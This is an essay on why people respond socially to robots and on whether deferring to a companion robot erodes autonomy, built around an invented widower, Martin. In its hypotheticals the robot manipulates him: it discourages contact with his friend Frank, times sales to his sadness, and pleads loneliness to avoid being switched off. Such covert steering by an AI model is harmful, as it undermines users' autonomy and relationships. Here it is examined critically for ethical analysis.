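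Politeness to the programmer doesn't seem to explain the results, because participants who had used two computers assumed that the same person had programmed both, so they should have been just as polite on the second one. Reeves and Nass are less convincing when they reject the idea that people were making believe. They reject it because no participant mentioned it, but they also hold that people can't report their social responses to media. If we shouldn't believe participants who deny being polite, the fact that none mentioned make-believe is weak evidence too.

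Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed further experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers and returned favours from them. They called these responses mindless and argued that neither anthropomorphism nor deliberate social behaviour could explain them. Reeves and Nass use "anthropomorphism" more narrowly than most writers, to mean the mistaken belief that an object is human. They think few people hold this belief and that people respond socially without it.

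Reeves and Nass give an evolutionary explanation for why people respond socially to computers. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people could safely respond to it as one without checking. People can still treat a computer as a tool, but Reeves and Nass say this takes effort and is harder for someone who is tired or distracted. An unwell person living alone with a talking robot may often be tired and distracted.

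Evidence from infants gives the automatic view some support. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, an analysis of consent to social robots, cite research showing that infants follow a robot's gaze as they would a person's, and studies in which people attributed agency or feelings to moving abstract shapes and even a moving stick. Infants can't agree to a pretence, so at least their response doesn't depend on one. But following a gaze is much simpler than making an excuse, which requires some idea of what a person owes a guest. And people who say that one triangle is chasing another may just be choosing the most convenient words. Berzuk and colleagues suggest that the responses have a biological basis and may be hard to resist even for well-informed people, though they acknowledge that nobody fully understands the mechanism.

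### When computers stopped being new

If these responses come from an ancient feature of the brain, thirty years of experience with computers should not have changed them. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, tested this by repeating the politeness experiment with 132 people. The procedure followed a 1999 version by Nass et al., which had ten students in each condition.

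| Study | Average rating, same computer | Average rating, different computer | Spread of answers, same computer | Spread of answers, different computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nass et al. | 5.6 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Heyselaar | 5.7 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The politeness effect had disappeared. Heyselaar argues that this is because people treat a technology as a social actor only while it is new. Most of the original participants had used computers for little besides email and word processing, so a computer that taught them and praised itself was new to them.

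However, the ratings on the different computer rose to the level that had once seemed polite. If people had merely stopped being polite, we might instead expect the ratings on the same computer to fall towards 4.5. Heyselaar mentions the possibility that people were polite on both because they now assume that computers share data. The two groups also lived thirty years apart in different countries, so their average ratings may not be comparable.

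The original effect may also have been smaller than it looked. Small studies that find an effect often overestimate it, and the experiments that confirmed the original were also small and came from the same researchers. We can't tell from one replication whether the effect has worn off or was always weaker. Either possibility is a problem for Reeves and Nass's claim that the responses occur in everyone, regardless of experience.

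Even when the theory was new, there was evidence that people do not treat media quite like real life. Schechtman et al. had people converse by text with a computer that gave scripted replies, but told some of them they were talking to a person in the next room. Those people did much more to build a relationship than the others did.

Heyselaar expects robots and chatbots to lose their social effect as well, perhaps within a generation. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that chatbots still have this effect for now, because they are new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) summarises other researchers' revision of the theory, in which people who use such systems often gradually learn separate habits for dealing with them, instead of applying the habits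 they use with people. The new habits could be just as automatic and involuntary as the old ones.

### Quick reactions and considered judgements

Some psychologists think that people anthropomorphise in two ways. A fast, intuitive process classifies something as humanlike, and they call this first impression implicit anthropomorphism. A slower process then reviews the impression and may correct it, and they call the result explicit anthropomorphism. A person could therefore sincerely say that a robot has no feelings while still reacting as if it did.

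In a 2018 study, Jakub Złotowski and colleagues had people play a quiz game with a robot. They measured explicit anthropomorphism with questionnaires and implicit anthropomorphism with a priming task, which picks up associations that people don't state. Participants' tendency to treat the robot as a social actor was related to the implicit measure but not the explicit one. Li and colleagues reported in 2022 that implicit and explicit measures of how much mind people see in a robot do not correlate.

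This would explain why Reeves and Nass's participants denied being polite. They were reporting their considered judgement, which was correct but had not determined their answers. But a missing correlation is fairly weak evidence of two separate processes, because two unreliable measures of the same thing may also fail to correlate.

### Playing along

Clark and Fischer (2023) offer the main alternative to the automatic view in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*. They argue that people understand a social robot much as they understand a statue, a puppet or a character on stage. Someone looking at Michelangelo's *David* can see a block of marble, a statue of a man, and David preparing to fight Goliath. Someone facing the humanoid robot Asimo can likewise see a machine, a machine shaped to represent somebody, and the character Asimo. People keep track of all three and can move quickly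 between them.

In one of Clark and Fischer's examples, a robot called Smooth offers drinks in English to three Danes. A woman takes a glass of water. When the robot says "Cheers!", she lifts her glass and says it back, although the robot has no arms and can't drink with her. She then talks to her friends in Danish in front of the robot, which would be rude if the robot were a person. Her friends don't greet the robot at all, and one walks around it to see what it is carrying. Clark and Fischer conclude that the woman is engaging with the character while remaining aware of the machine, and that her friends understand the pretense but choose not to join in.

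People's willingness to play along with a robot varies. In three studies that Clark and Fischer cite, 97 per cent of children and teenagers returned a robot's greeting, compared with 78 per cent of people in the lobby of a concert hall and 40 per cent of people trying a robotic wheelchair. They argue that a response can't be automatic if so many people don't make it, though they accept that some of the underlying processes, such as understanding speech, are automatic.

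This argument is inconclusive, because people can feel an urge to reply and suppress it, and the studies differed in their robots, settings and participants' ages. A talking wheelchair may simply seem less like a person. The behaviour of the woman who said "Cheers!" to Smooth is better evidence, because she changed how she treated the same robot from one moment to the next.

Clark and Fischer also use their theory to explain some odd answers. Peter Kahn and colleagues let 90 children and teenagers spend 15 minutes with a robot called Robovie and then interviewed them. Sixty per cent said that Robovie had feelings, but 89 per cent said that a person could sell it. Clark and Fischer suggest that "Robovie" meant the character in the question about feelings and the machine in the question about selling. Similarly, some owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo called it a pal or a member of the family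 on an online forum, yet three quarters of the postings contained words such as "toy", "battery" or "computer".

Both sides can agree that people know they are responding to a machine, since Reeves and Nass's own participants were computer experts. The two sides disagree about whether that knowledge helps shape the response or has no effect on it.

### What the critics said

In a response to Clark and Fischer's article, Malle and Zhao (2023) pointed out that it makes both a philosophical claim, that robots are depictions of social agents, and a psychological claim, that people think of them as depictions. The distinction matters for consent because a user may not think of a robot as a depiction even if it is one. Very young children are an obvious example. Clark and Fischer cite evidence that children don't tell fictional worlds apart as adults do until they are at least seven.

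Other critics thought the theory separated robots too sharply from people, or the character too sharply from the machine. *Who's there? Depicting identity in interaction* (2023) argues that people also depict social roles whenever they deal with one another. Carroll (2023), in *When Pinocchio becomes a real boy*, observes that social robots blur the distinction between the character and the object that represents it. This blurring seems important to their appeal. A puppet's operator is usually nearby, but a robot moves and answers without any visible help. Clark and Fischer acknowledge that some users do not know who controls the robot.

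In *On depicting social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) reply to several comments that people treat robots as real social agents. They argue that a social robot, however realistic, is no more a real social agent than a toy dog is a real dog. They add that people's emotions are nevertheless real, as they are at the cinema. Clark admits that he sometimes shouts "Watch out!" at the characters when he watches crime films at home.

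Clark and Fischer conceded more to Byron Reeves, who wrote one of the comments. Reeves now accepts that people imagine things when they deal with robots, but adds that they also have fast, involuntary "natural responses", such as the lift an IMAX audience feel in their stomachs when the camera flies over a mountain ridge. Clark and Fischer agree that these responses are part of what makes a robot seem real. The two positions are now close, since Reeves and Nass had already allowed that people can think their way out of a response, and Clark and Fischer now allow that some responses come before thought. They still disagree about which is the normal case and how hard a response is to stop.

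### Trusting the character, checking the product

Sweeney is closer to Clark and Fischer than to Reeves and Nass. In her "fictional dualism", users can switch between a robot's character and the product underneath. She imagines owning a Paro robot seal named Snowy, who makes her laugh and seems to care about her health. Then she reads that the manufacturer has fitted Paros with a device that records private conversations, and sells the recordings to a marketing company. The robot behaves exactly as before, but Sweeney expects she would stop trusting Snowy.

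The example shows why Sweeney thinks trust must rest on the reliability of the product. Trust between people depends on friendly behaviour usually being some evidence of what a person intends, but a robot has no intentions for its behaviour to reveal. A person who befriends someone in order to betray them may also show some strain, whereas a robot can be affectionate while passing on private data without feeling any. Sweeney therefore rejects Coeckelbergh's view that trust can rest on appearances alone. She wants users to keep checking the product and manufacturers to disclose everything it can do.

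This requires users to do a lot. They can notice that Snowy has become less affectionate, but they can't see that an update has changed where the recordings go. Sweeney relies on users remembering, "on brief reflection", that the character is a façade, but Paro's users include people with dementia, who may not reliably remember this.

Sweeney also disagrees with Clark and Fischer about who creates the character. Sweeney thinks each user makes it up in response to the robot's features, while Clark and Fischer think users try to work out what the robot's makers intended. Sweeney's description suits a Roomba that a family has named, but Clark and Fischer's suits Hyodol better, because a company gave the doll its personality and many of its lines. A woman who plays along with Hyodol is taking part in the company's story, and she may have agreed to that without agreeing to everything the company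 uses the story for.

### "I know it's only a machine"

Suppose the woman with the rabbit is on her way to bed one night when it asks about her day. She is tired and doesn't want to talk. She tells herself, "I know it's only a machine," but still feels it would be rude not to answer, so she does.

The automatic view explains this easily. Her belief about the rabbit is true and sincere, but it doesn't produce the feeling. She could ignore the question, but that takes effort, which is especially hard for a tired person.

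Clark and Fischer can explain why she enjoys talking to the rabbit on other nights, but they have a harder time explaining why she feels bound to go on when she would like to stop. They could say that fiction produces real feelings, which may outlast the wish to play. In one experiment they cite, about a fifth of the students cried at a film clip about a mother's grief. But viewers who want to stop watching a film can leave without apologising to the characters.

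Sweeney's switch doesn't quite work here either, because the woman has already reminded herself that the rabbit is a product and the feeling is still there. Sweeney could reply that her theory concerns trust, and that someone may feel obliged to answer a robot she doesn't trust.

Of these accounts, the automatic one fits the woman best, while the pretence account fits the Dane with the glass of water better. A simpler possibility is that the woman thinks the researchers will hear her answer, or that she dislikes being rude to anything. A Hyodol user may know that some of her recordings go to a welfare worker, and answer so that he won't worry. She would then be talking to a person through the doll, not responding automatically or pretending.

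### How researchers could tell

Self-report can't settle whether people know they are responding to a machine. Gaudiello, Zibetti and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust as indicator of robot functional and social acceptance* that questionnaires put people in a reflective frame of mind, so the answers may not reflect their spontaneous reactions. The wording of a question can also mislead. Clark and Fischer suspect that people would answer differently if researchers asked whether a robot's *machinery* felt pain, instead of referring to the robot by name.

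Gaudiello and colleagues used behaviour instead. They had 56 adults answer questions alongside the humanoid robot iCub, and counted how often they gave up their own answer for the robot's. People did this more when judging which of two objects was heavier than when choosing which item suited a particular situation. The researchers borrowed this measure from Nass, who regarded such conformity as mindless. But people can sensibly suppose that a robot's sensors can weigh things, so conforming on that question need not be mindless.

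Response times are more informative, because people may hesitate even if they end up ignoring the robot. For instance, people were slow to switch off the Nao that begged them not to. They may have had to overcome an urge to obey, or they may have been wondering whether the plea was a fault or part of the experiment.

A better test would give people a reason not to respond. Researchers could pay participants to ignore everything a robot says for ten minutes while they do another task. If they are only playing along, they should be able to stop at once, and the robot's questions should distract them no more than the same questions on a radio. If their responses are automatic, they should make slips or lose time whenever the robot speaks to them. Researchers could strengthen the test by asking half the participants to remember a long number, leaving them less attention to spare. On Reeves and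 Nass's account, this half should respond to the robot more. Clark and Fischer could not easily explain such a result, though they say that staying immersed in a fiction takes no extra effort.

Reminding users that the robot is a machine could help too. Clark and Fischer say that people stop playing along when something goes wrong, as when an actor forgets a line. A researcher could open the robot's battery compartment in front of the user and observe how she behaves immediately afterwards and an hour later. Both views allow for her to respond less socially at first, so the later observation is more useful. If she starts responding socially again, the researcher could ask her to stop, which should be easy if she is only playing.

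### Attachment

These tests concern single responses, but people also become attached to things they know aren't real. In psychology, a *parasocial* relationship is a one-sided emotional bond with a television presenter, a fictional character or an artificial companion. Berzuk and colleagues argue that people may be unable to avoid forming one with a robot even if properly informed, just as viewers grow fond of characters they know are invented.

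Attachment makes the pretence view less reassuring. A person may choose to play along each time her robot greets her, and still find after a year that she can't bear to give it up. She agreed to each conversation but never considered the attachment as a whole. Unlike a television character, a robot also answers her, uses her name and may say that it missed her, so the relationship seems mutual.

Berzuk and colleagues' most striking example is Replika, a companion app with a text chatbot. In 2023, the chatbot stopped having erotic conversations with users. Users were so upset that the company posted information about suicide prevention, and it later restored the feature for existing users. These people had downloaded an app, so they must have known that it was software. Their distress shows that people can become attached to a chatbot even when they know what it is, but it doesn't show how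 common such strong attachment is.

Attachment doesn't always grow with time, either. Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and found it less likeable and less intimate with each conversation. Some people in the rabbit study missed it once it was gone, but one said this lasted only "for the first couple of days".

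## When does unchosen deference reduce a person's autonomy?

Children trust their parents without ever deciding to, and hardly anyone thinks this violates their autonomy. They pick up a language, table manners and often a religion in the same way. John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) starts from the fact that no person is self-made. A theory of autonomy therefore has to explain why people's values are their own when acquired in some ways but not in others.

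Researchers who work with robots sometimes use a much stricter standard. HRI Value Compass' *Autonomy*, an entry in an online guide to values in human–robot interaction, defines autonomy as "the freedom of thinking, without being under the influence of external agents." Nobody raised in a family would meet this definition, because families influence how children think.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), accounts of autonomy often have two parts. *Competency* conditions concern abilities such as clear thinking and self-control, and *authenticity* conditions require that the desires a person acts on are really hers. Any plausible account must also count most adults as autonomous. But a person can govern her life well in general and still not govern one part of it, like a smoker who can't give up cigarettes. A robot could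 therefore reduce someone's autonomy over his shopping or his friendships without reducing it in the rest of his life.

An adult who lives with a robot is more like a spouse in a long marriage than a small child with a parent, because a small child has little judgement of his own yet for the parent to displace.

### A widower and his robot

In an invented case, Martin is 76, and his wife Ruth died two years ago. For forty years she did the shopping and decided who came to dinner. He never chose to leave these things to her, and none of their friends thought he had lost his autonomy.

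Martin's daughter buys him a companion robot to remind him to take his tablets, which it does well. In spring it tells him he is out of soup and offers to order some. By summer it puts together his weekly grocery order, and he says yes without listening to the list. It also announces his calls. When his old colleague Frank rings, it remarks that Martin sounds tired, and on Thursdays it tells him that the choir is meeting. After a year he eats what the robot orders, sees the people from the choir, and hasn't spoken to Frank since August. He agreed to every step but has never considered the arrangement as a whole.

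The story leaves open whether Martin has noticed how much the robot decides, whether he approves, whether its advice is good, and whether it serves his interests or somebody else's. Philosophers disagree about which of these matter.

### Whether he approves

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people, unlike other animals, have desires about their own desires. A drug addict has a first-order desire for the drug. An unwilling addict also has a second-order desire not to act on this craving, so when he takes the drug, he acts against a will that is more truly his. A willing addict is glad to have the craving and would try to restore it if it faded.

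On this view, Martin governs himself if he wants to be the kind of man who follows his robot's suggestions, just as he was content to follow Ruth's. He doesn't govern himself if he tells himself every week to ring Frank and lets the robot talk him out of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that, on strict versions of the view, it doesn't matter where a person's higher-order attitudes came from or whether they are well informed. On those versions, Martin's autonomy doesn't depend on whether the robot's advice is good or whether a supermarket pays for it.

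If Martin hasn't noticed the robot's influence, he has no attitude towards it. Frankfurt called a creature without any second-order preferences a "wanton", but that label seems too harsh for someone who just hasn't thought about his groceries. We could ask what Martin would think if he noticed the influence, but that is a different test, because it doesn't depend on what he actually wants.

A more serious problem is that the robot may have caused his approval. Suppose it tells him every evening how well they manage together, and after a year he sincerely agrees. Critics of Frankfurt have long pointed out that manipulation can distort a person's judgements about his desires as easily as the desires themselves. Requiring him to approve of his approval raises the same problem again, as does every further level of approval.

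Frankfurt later replied that the series can stop where a person is satisfied with his motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes this satisfaction as an absence of "restlessness or resistance". The reply doesn't help much with companion robots because their purpose is to keep people content. Martin's contentment therefore can't show that the robot hasn't interfered with his judgement. Most people also found Sabour and colleagues' manipulative text chatbots helpful.

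### How he came to approve

Christman's solution is to look at how a desire developed. As Mele quotes him in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if he didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if he had paid attention. Christman also requires that nothing impaired the person's ability to reflect.

Suppose Martin reads the robot's log. If he finds a year of ordinary suggestions, he may not mind. But if he finds that the robot mentioned his tiredness every time Frank rang and never when the choir did, he might be angry, even though he likes the choir. Baier tests trust in much the same way, by whether it would survive the truth about it.

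The historical test works well for trust formed in childhood. Most adults can look back on how they learned to trust their parents without wishing they had resisted, and many of those who do wish it have good reason.

Asking Martin to read the log doesn't fully escape the problem of tainted approval, because he has already lived with the robot for a year. Christman's condition about reflection rules out a distorted answer in principle, but to apply it we'd have to know whether the robot had distorted Martin's reflection, which is a large part of what we were trying to find out. His daughter could take the robot away for a month and then ask him, but by then he might be lonely enough to accept anything. He might also object to the process but welcome the result, for instance if the robot had flattered him into joining the choir and he now loves singing.

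Christman later set a weaker condition for autonomy. According to a review of his 2009 book *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he came to hold that a person is autonomous if sustained reflection doesn't leave her alienated from her life. She needn't be able to give up her commitments, since some commitments define people completely. Martin might therefore be autonomous even if he can't imagine living without the robot.

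Other philosophers think an autonomous person must be able to change her mind when she has good reason to. Suppose Martin's doctor tells him to cut down on salt, but the robot keeps ordering the same soup. If he goes on eating it because the robot chose it, he has lost an important part of that ability, however settled he feels. A mother who could never abandon her child is committed to a person she loves and can still reconsider nearly everything she does for him, whereas Martin is committed to letting the robot reconsider his choices for him.

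Bad advice alone doesn't reduce Martin's autonomy. A patient who follows a mistaken doctor still governs himself if he would listen to a second opinion. But a run of bad advice can show whether Martin is still paying attention, which we couldn't tell if the advice were good.

### What the relationship does to him

Relational accounts of autonomy start from the fact that people learn, and continue, to govern themselves among other people. In *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, Baumann (2008) distinguishes causal accounts, on which relationships help or hinder a person's capacity for autonomy, from constitutive accounts, on which a person's social position is part of what it is to be autonomous.

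A causal theorist would ask how a year with the robot has affected Martin's confidence. Several philosophers regard self-trust and self-respect as necessary for autonomy, because a person who thinks his own judgement is worthless can hardly rely on it to govern himself. If the robot broke down, Martin might enjoy choosing his own dinner again, or he might find in the supermarket that he no longer trusted himself to choose correctly.

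Constitutive accounts are stricter. *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy* (Formosa, 2021) describes a much-discussed example, a 1950s housewife who sincerely believes that her husband should control her. Frankfurt's test would count her as autonomous. Constitutive theorists tend to deny that she is, because someone else has authority over her life, and they could say the same of Martin if the robot decides whom he sees. Critics reply that, on this view, only people who live in ways the theorist approves of can be autonomous. A nun who freely takes a vow of obedience would also seem to lack autonomy.

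Martin's friendships matter more here than his groceries. Frank would be the first to ask why Martin never comes out any more. If the robot leads Martin to talk to fewer people, he loses contact with those most likely to notice its influence, and has less chance of learning anything that would make him reconsider.

*Designing Mutually Vulnerable Human-Robot Interaction* (Daus, 2021) describes more specifically what a robot can't give a person. Two people are *mutually vulnerable* when the same risk threatens both, even if it would hurt them in different ways. A doctor and a patient, for example, are both vulnerable to a treatment's failure. Each can trust the other not to bring the risk about, because doing so would harm them both. Daus thinks this trust makes people freer, because each can act unpredictably without endangering the relationship. Two colleagues who both need a project to succeed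 will forgive each other a missed deadline, and old friends will forgive a forgotten date.

Daus's model for this is the relationship between mother and child as the philosopher Virginia Held describes it. Both would suffer if the relationship ended, so it usually survives great changes in either of them. This gives the child the security to become somebody different, which helps explain why his unchosen trust doesn't threaten his autonomy. Ruth, too, had a stake in the marriage. If Martin had come to hate her cooking or her friends, she would have had to live with an unhappy husband.

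Berzuk and colleagues observe that people expect those they deal with to be about as vulnerable as they are, but a social robot can influence people without being open to influence in the same way. A robot can express vulnerability even though it has nothing to lose, and experiments suggest that people trust it more when it does. Daus argues that this isn't enough for autonomy, because the robot would also have to recognise what Martin has at stake and give him more freedom accordingly. Since engineers can't yet build such a robot, Daus proposes that anyone who receives a companion robot should also get a social worker. Martin and the social worker would work together to make the robot useful, and he would gain a human relationship.

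The proposal is sensible, but shared risk doesn't guarantee freedom. A jealous husband and his wife may both dread the end of their marriage, and his dread may make him watch her more closely. The company that made Martin's robot would also lose his payments if he gave the robot up, so it has a reason to hold on to him rather than give him room. Ruth's stake was different because she cared about Martin himself. Daus also acknowledges that some people feel freer with a robot because it doesn't judge them.

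### Influence he could not have noticed

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue that the harm lies in how an influence works. They define manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions, which he either isn't aware of or can't easily detect because it undermines the assumptions he would normally rely on to notice it. Persuasion offers a person reasons or incentives, and coercion leaves him only one acceptable option, but in both cases he knows what is happening. A manipulated person thinks he made up his own mind, but someone else interfered with how he decided.

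The only essential feature of manipulation is that it is hidden. It usually also exploits some weakness in how people decide, and it works best when the manipulator targets a particular person's weaknesses. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum accept, for instance, that Uber pressured its drivers by automatically lining up the next ride before the last one had ended, but they don't regard this as clearly manipulative because drivers could see what was happening.

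The robot's standing order for groceries is similar. It makes agreeing easier than refusing, but it does so openly. If the robot has learned that Martin spends more when he is sad, and it waits to mention a new armchair until he is sad, the influence is hidden, exploits a weakness and targets him personally.

By this definition, people can also manipulate someone for his own good. In one of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's examples, friends of someone who plans an evening of drinking post articles about alcohol and weight gain where he will see them. He reads them and decides not to drink, as he already thought he should. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum still regard this as manipulation, because the friends influenced his decision without his knowledge. Martin's daughter would be doing the same if she secretly set the robot to steer him towards vegetables and the choir.

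The requirement that the influence be hidden excludes some troubling cases. Suppose Martin knows that a programmer made the robot sound hurt, but he still gives in whenever he hears that tone. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would say that the robot coerces him if he can't resist, and that he has merely acted on a bad reason if he can. Neither description fits him well, because the robot hasn't threatened him and he doesn't think its hurt tone is a reason to give in.

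They also hold that somebody must intend the influence to be hidden. A robot's software might learn by trial and error that Martin agrees more readily after nine in the evening, without anyone at the company knowing or wanting this. Martin would be just as unaware of the influence, but by their account nobody would have manipulated him. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation is always careless but only sometimes hidden. On this view, a manipulator wants the influence to work and doesn't care whether it shows the other person any reasons. This covers the hurt voice and, if stretched somewhat, a company that trains its software to get agreement by any means that works.

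In 2011, Nynke Tromp, Paul Hekkert and Peter-Paul Verbeek, who study design, gave designers a way to classify such influences by *force*, or how strongly a product pushes people towards some behaviour, and by *salience*, or how noticeable the push is to them. The four names in this grid are theirs, and the examples are from Martin's invented household.

| | Weak force | Strong force |
|---|---|---|
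| **Apparent** | Persuasive: the robot explains why fish would be healthier than tinned soup | Coercive: it won't order wine until he has taken his tablets |
| **Hidden** | Seductive: it sounds a little happier when he chooses the choir | Decisive: it leaves Frank off the list of people he can call |

The grid shows that a hidden influence can be weak. Martin could easily ignore the happier voice once someone pointed it out. Leaving Frank off the list is worse, because Martin doesn't choose and doesn't know there was a choice.

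People can also notice an influence less over time, even if no one hides it. When the robot first offered to order soup, Martin thought about his answer. After thirty weeks, he says yes while filling the kettle. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition doesn't cover this change, because the robot still makes the offer as openly as it did in the spring. But Gladden had this kind of change in mind when he wrote about obedience growing out of small acts.

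### Where the tests disagree

The tests give different verdicts on several versions of Martin's case.

| Martin's situation | Frankfurt: does he govern himself? | Christman: does he govern himself? | Relational accounts: does he govern himself? | Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum: is it manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He knows how much the robot decides and is glad of it | Yes | Yes, if he accepts how it happened | Not if he has lost his confidence, or if the robot now has authority over him | No |
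| He knows, wants to stop and keeps giving in | No | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| He is glad of it, but doesn't know that a supermarket pays for the advice | Yes | Not if he would object | Doubtful | Yes |
| He is glad of it, but doesn't know that his daughter is steering him | Yes | Depends on whether he would mind | Depends on how they get on | Yes |

Frankfurt's test gives its least plausible result in the supermarket case, because it would be strange to say that Martin is in charge of his shopping when he would cancel the whole arrangement if he read one line of the contract. But the definition of manipulation doesn't cover the man who knows about the robot's influence and can't stop giving in, so it isn't a complete account of lost autonomy, and it wasn't meant to be one.

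Whose interests a robot serves affects a person's autonomy less directly than people tend to assume. A cheesemonger who recommends his own cheddar profits from the advice without reducing his customers' autonomy. The supermarket's payment matters because Martin doesn't know about it, and because it makes the advice likely to be bad for him whenever his interests and the shop's diverge. His daughter's scheme also takes some autonomy from him, but she may well tell him about it one day, and she will have to face him if he is furious.

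Christman's question, whether Martin would accept how his deference came about, is probably the best place to start. But Martin must also still be able to find out what the robot is doing and act on what he learns. His reliance on Ruth meets both conditions. He could see what was in her shopping basket, Frank could tell him that she was keeping him at home too much, and he could complain to her. Unchosen deference to a robot can meet them too, but this becomes less likely as the robot's reasons get harder to see and Martin's other relationships weaken.

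### Which decisions to hand over

Formosa argues that a robot can increase its user's autonomy by making more decisions itself. In one of his examples, Sally, an elderly woman who can't move around by herself, would like a cup of tea while she reads her novel. A robot that can make the tea lets her do something she values and couldn't do before. She would gain nothing from steering the robot around the cat herself, since she would have to stop reading. Sam, a businessman, has a robot that picks out his shirt and orders his taxi, which gives him time to read the papers for his meeting.

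Robots could also strengthen the abilities that autonomy depends on. Formosa suggests that an encouraging robot might build a person's self-trust, and that one that recognised strong emotion might wait to carry out a drastic order until its owner had calmed down. A review of studies with older adults gives a little support to the first idea. It found signs that social robots reduce loneliness and anxiety, although few of the studies were high quality. But in one experiment, people's self-esteem fell when a robot rejected them.

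The harms Formosa lists are partly the reverse of these benefits. A robot may take over important choices, let its user's skills decay, or steer him towards things he doesn't really want. It may also make his autonomy fragile, because a faulty software update could take away abilities he had come to count on. A maker disrespects a customer if its robot detects that he is depressed and the maker uses this to sell him an upgrade. Formosa doesn't regard dependence itself as a harm, since most people willingly depend on friends and family.

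He distinguishes robots that act only when asked (*opt in*), robots that act unless someone stops them (*opt out*), and robots that nobody can stop (*no way out*). People tend to accept what automated systems suggest, so an opt-out robot may in practice leave people little more control than one with no way out. For example, Martin can still change his grocery order, but he no longer hears what is in it.

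Formosa distinguishes cases mainly by how important the choice is. Letting a robot make trivial choices frees people for better ones, but letting it decide whom they date or where their child goes to school reduces their autonomy somewhat, even if they asked it to and it chooses well. Which choices are important varies from person to person. If Martin were a retired chef, the weekly shop might be the best part of his week, and losing it would matter much more than losing a few calls from Frank.

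Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, offered a more demanding test for when it makes sense to follow someone else's judgement. On his account, an authority is normally justified if a person would better follow the reasons that already apply to him by obeying it than by deciding for himself. The authority's instruction then replaces his own weighing of those reasons. Raz was thinking mainly of governments, but the idea fits the tablets well. Martin already has good reason to take them at the right times, and he manages this better with the robot than without it.

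The paid recommendations fail Raz's test because they are based on the supermarket's reasons instead of Martin's. Raz also excluded matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Friendship seems to be one of these. Even if the robot could predict perfectly which people would make Martin happiest, a friend he saw because it told him to would have some reason to feel slighted. Gladden's hope that people might benefit from obeying a robot wiser than they are would therefore be reasonable for only some parts of life.

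Raz's test sets out when deference is justified, but Martin could pass it by luck. In *Computers in control* (1999), Kuflik explains what he would have to do to defer reasonably. Kuflik thinks that people can sensibly defer to greater expertise, whether human or computer, but can't sensibly give up "background-oversight" responsibility. They must check from time to time that the expert is doing what they authorised, and be ready to withdraw the authority if it isn't.

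Martin never authorised the robot to do anything beyond reminders, so he has no original instruction to check its other work against. He could fix this by deciding now what he wants it to handle. Some of that work would then be easy to check, since he can taste the soup and read the bill. The evenings he might have spent with Frank are much harder to check, because he doesn't know what he missed.

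Kuflik agrees with Raz that some things are not for others to do, however well they would do them. His examples are choosing a present for a friend and solving the daily crossword. He also warns that people who rely on computers so much that they lose touch with the experience behind the programming will magnify human error instead of correcting it.

In 2010, the legal scholar Ian Kerr worried that digital locks, which stop people from copying music or films, could harm people's character. He argued that someone who can't do wrong gets no practice in doing right. He drew on Aristotle's view that people become good by acting well repeatedly, until they can judge for themselves what a situation demands. Kerr feared that too many locks would automate virtue and leave people less able to exercise it.

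Martin's robot might send his sister a birthday card every year and a kind message when her dog dies. She would hear from him more often than before, yet he would hardly be thinking of her. If the robot only reminded him of the date and left him to find the words, Kerr's worry would mostly disappear, since a paper diary does the same. Martin is also 76 and has had plenty of practice, so a child who grew up with such a robot would be a more serious case. Formosa discusses a similar fear, Shannon Vallor's idea of moral "deskilling", but there is little evidence yet on whether social robots have this effect.

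### Attachment and dependency by design

Martin may simply be fond of his robot. Some recent writers argue that critics have been too quick to treat such fondness as a harm. *Protecting Youth Autonomy from Relational AI* (Zarkos, 2026) makes this argument about children and teenagers who use text chatbots. Zarkos distinguishes feeling connected to a system from depending on it, and both from manipulation that exploits trust. Zarkos argues that young people don't lose their agency just because a conversation feels like a relationship, and that adults who assume otherwise are being paternalistic. For Zarkos, the important question is whether the provider's design lets young people set limits and leave without undue pressure.

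Conversational memory, for example, can help a system give better support, but it also creates a shared history that makes the relationship harder to end. Whether the feature serves the user or keeps him attached depends on what else the company does with it. Zarkos found nine sources that met strict criteria for direct evidence about minors, and none was a long-term study of whether chatbots cause harm. The distinction between serving users and keeping them attached therefore rests more on moral argument than on data, and there is even less evidence about elderly people and robots.

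The line is also harder to draw than Zarkos's account suggests, because attachment strengthens other influences even if nobody designed it to. HRI Value Compass describes research on a companion robot for people who drink alone. They were more likely to follow its suggestions when it was good company than when it tried to moderate their drinking, and rapport made it more persuasive still. Berzuk and colleagues cite studies that link one-sided emotional bonds to impulse buying. A company could build an affectionate robot without intending to use it to sell anything, and a later owner of the company could use that affection to sell things.

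Still, the distinction gives Martin's daughter something to check. She could ask him to leave the robot off for a weekend and listen to what it says when he goes to switch it off. If it wishes him a pleasant weekend, his reluctance is probably his own. If it tells him it will be lonely without him, somebody wrote that line or trained the robot to produce it, and Martin has to resist it every time he thinks of seeing Frank instead.

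## Can anyone give informed consent to a social robot's influence?

Martin agreed to the tablet reminders, the soup and the standing order, but nobody asked him whether he wanted a robot to influence what he ate and whom he saw. Berzuk and colleagues, computer scientists and legal scholars at the University of Manitoba, doubt that it would have been enough for his daughter to ask him on the first day, with a clear leaflet and plenty of time for questions. They think a social robot's design misleads people about what they are dealing with, so they are not properly informed. The design also sways their choices, so their consent may not really be their own.

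### A false picture and a swayed choice

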